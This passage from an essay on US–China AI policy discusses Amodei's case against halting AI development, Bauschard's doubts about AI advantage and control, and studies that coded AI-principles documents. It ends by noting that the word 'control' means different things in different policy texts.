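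Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That fear is mainly of a state that controls its AI and uses it to dominate others. He also expects well-directed AI to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly, which makes control useful in a contest. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely, a limit the company would apply to itself. Anthropic also profits from selling frontier models, and Sacks's remark about liability is a reminder that its interest in safety isn't purely altruistic.

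Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks, if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?" Amodei would answer that slowing down makes control more likely. The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project offered no plan to slow down, so the question is harder for it to answer.

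### Counting words in both countries

Close reading can favor convenient sentences, so a systematic count would be a useful check. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, comes closest to one. They analyzed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in the original languages, using categories adapted from the AGORA database, and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems.

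That is evidence that the two countries worry about some of the same faults in AI. But the study looked for common ground, so it coded which risks and remedies each document covers, not whether the writers thought a poorly controlled system would still make their country stronger.

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which predates ChatGPT, Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center coded 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies in many countries, including China and the US. Across all countries together, 81 percent of the sets included safety and security, and 69 percent included human control of technology. The human control category covers much more than an AI that nobody can stop, because it includes a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, such as a refused loan.

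Simple keyword counts would do worse, because "control" is almost as ambiguous in English as *kekong* is in Chinese. In Washington it often refers to export controls. In the September accord, "controls" are a company's internal checks, as in a bank audit. A search for "artificial intelligence" could also miss many US documents from October 2026 onward, because on the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term too.
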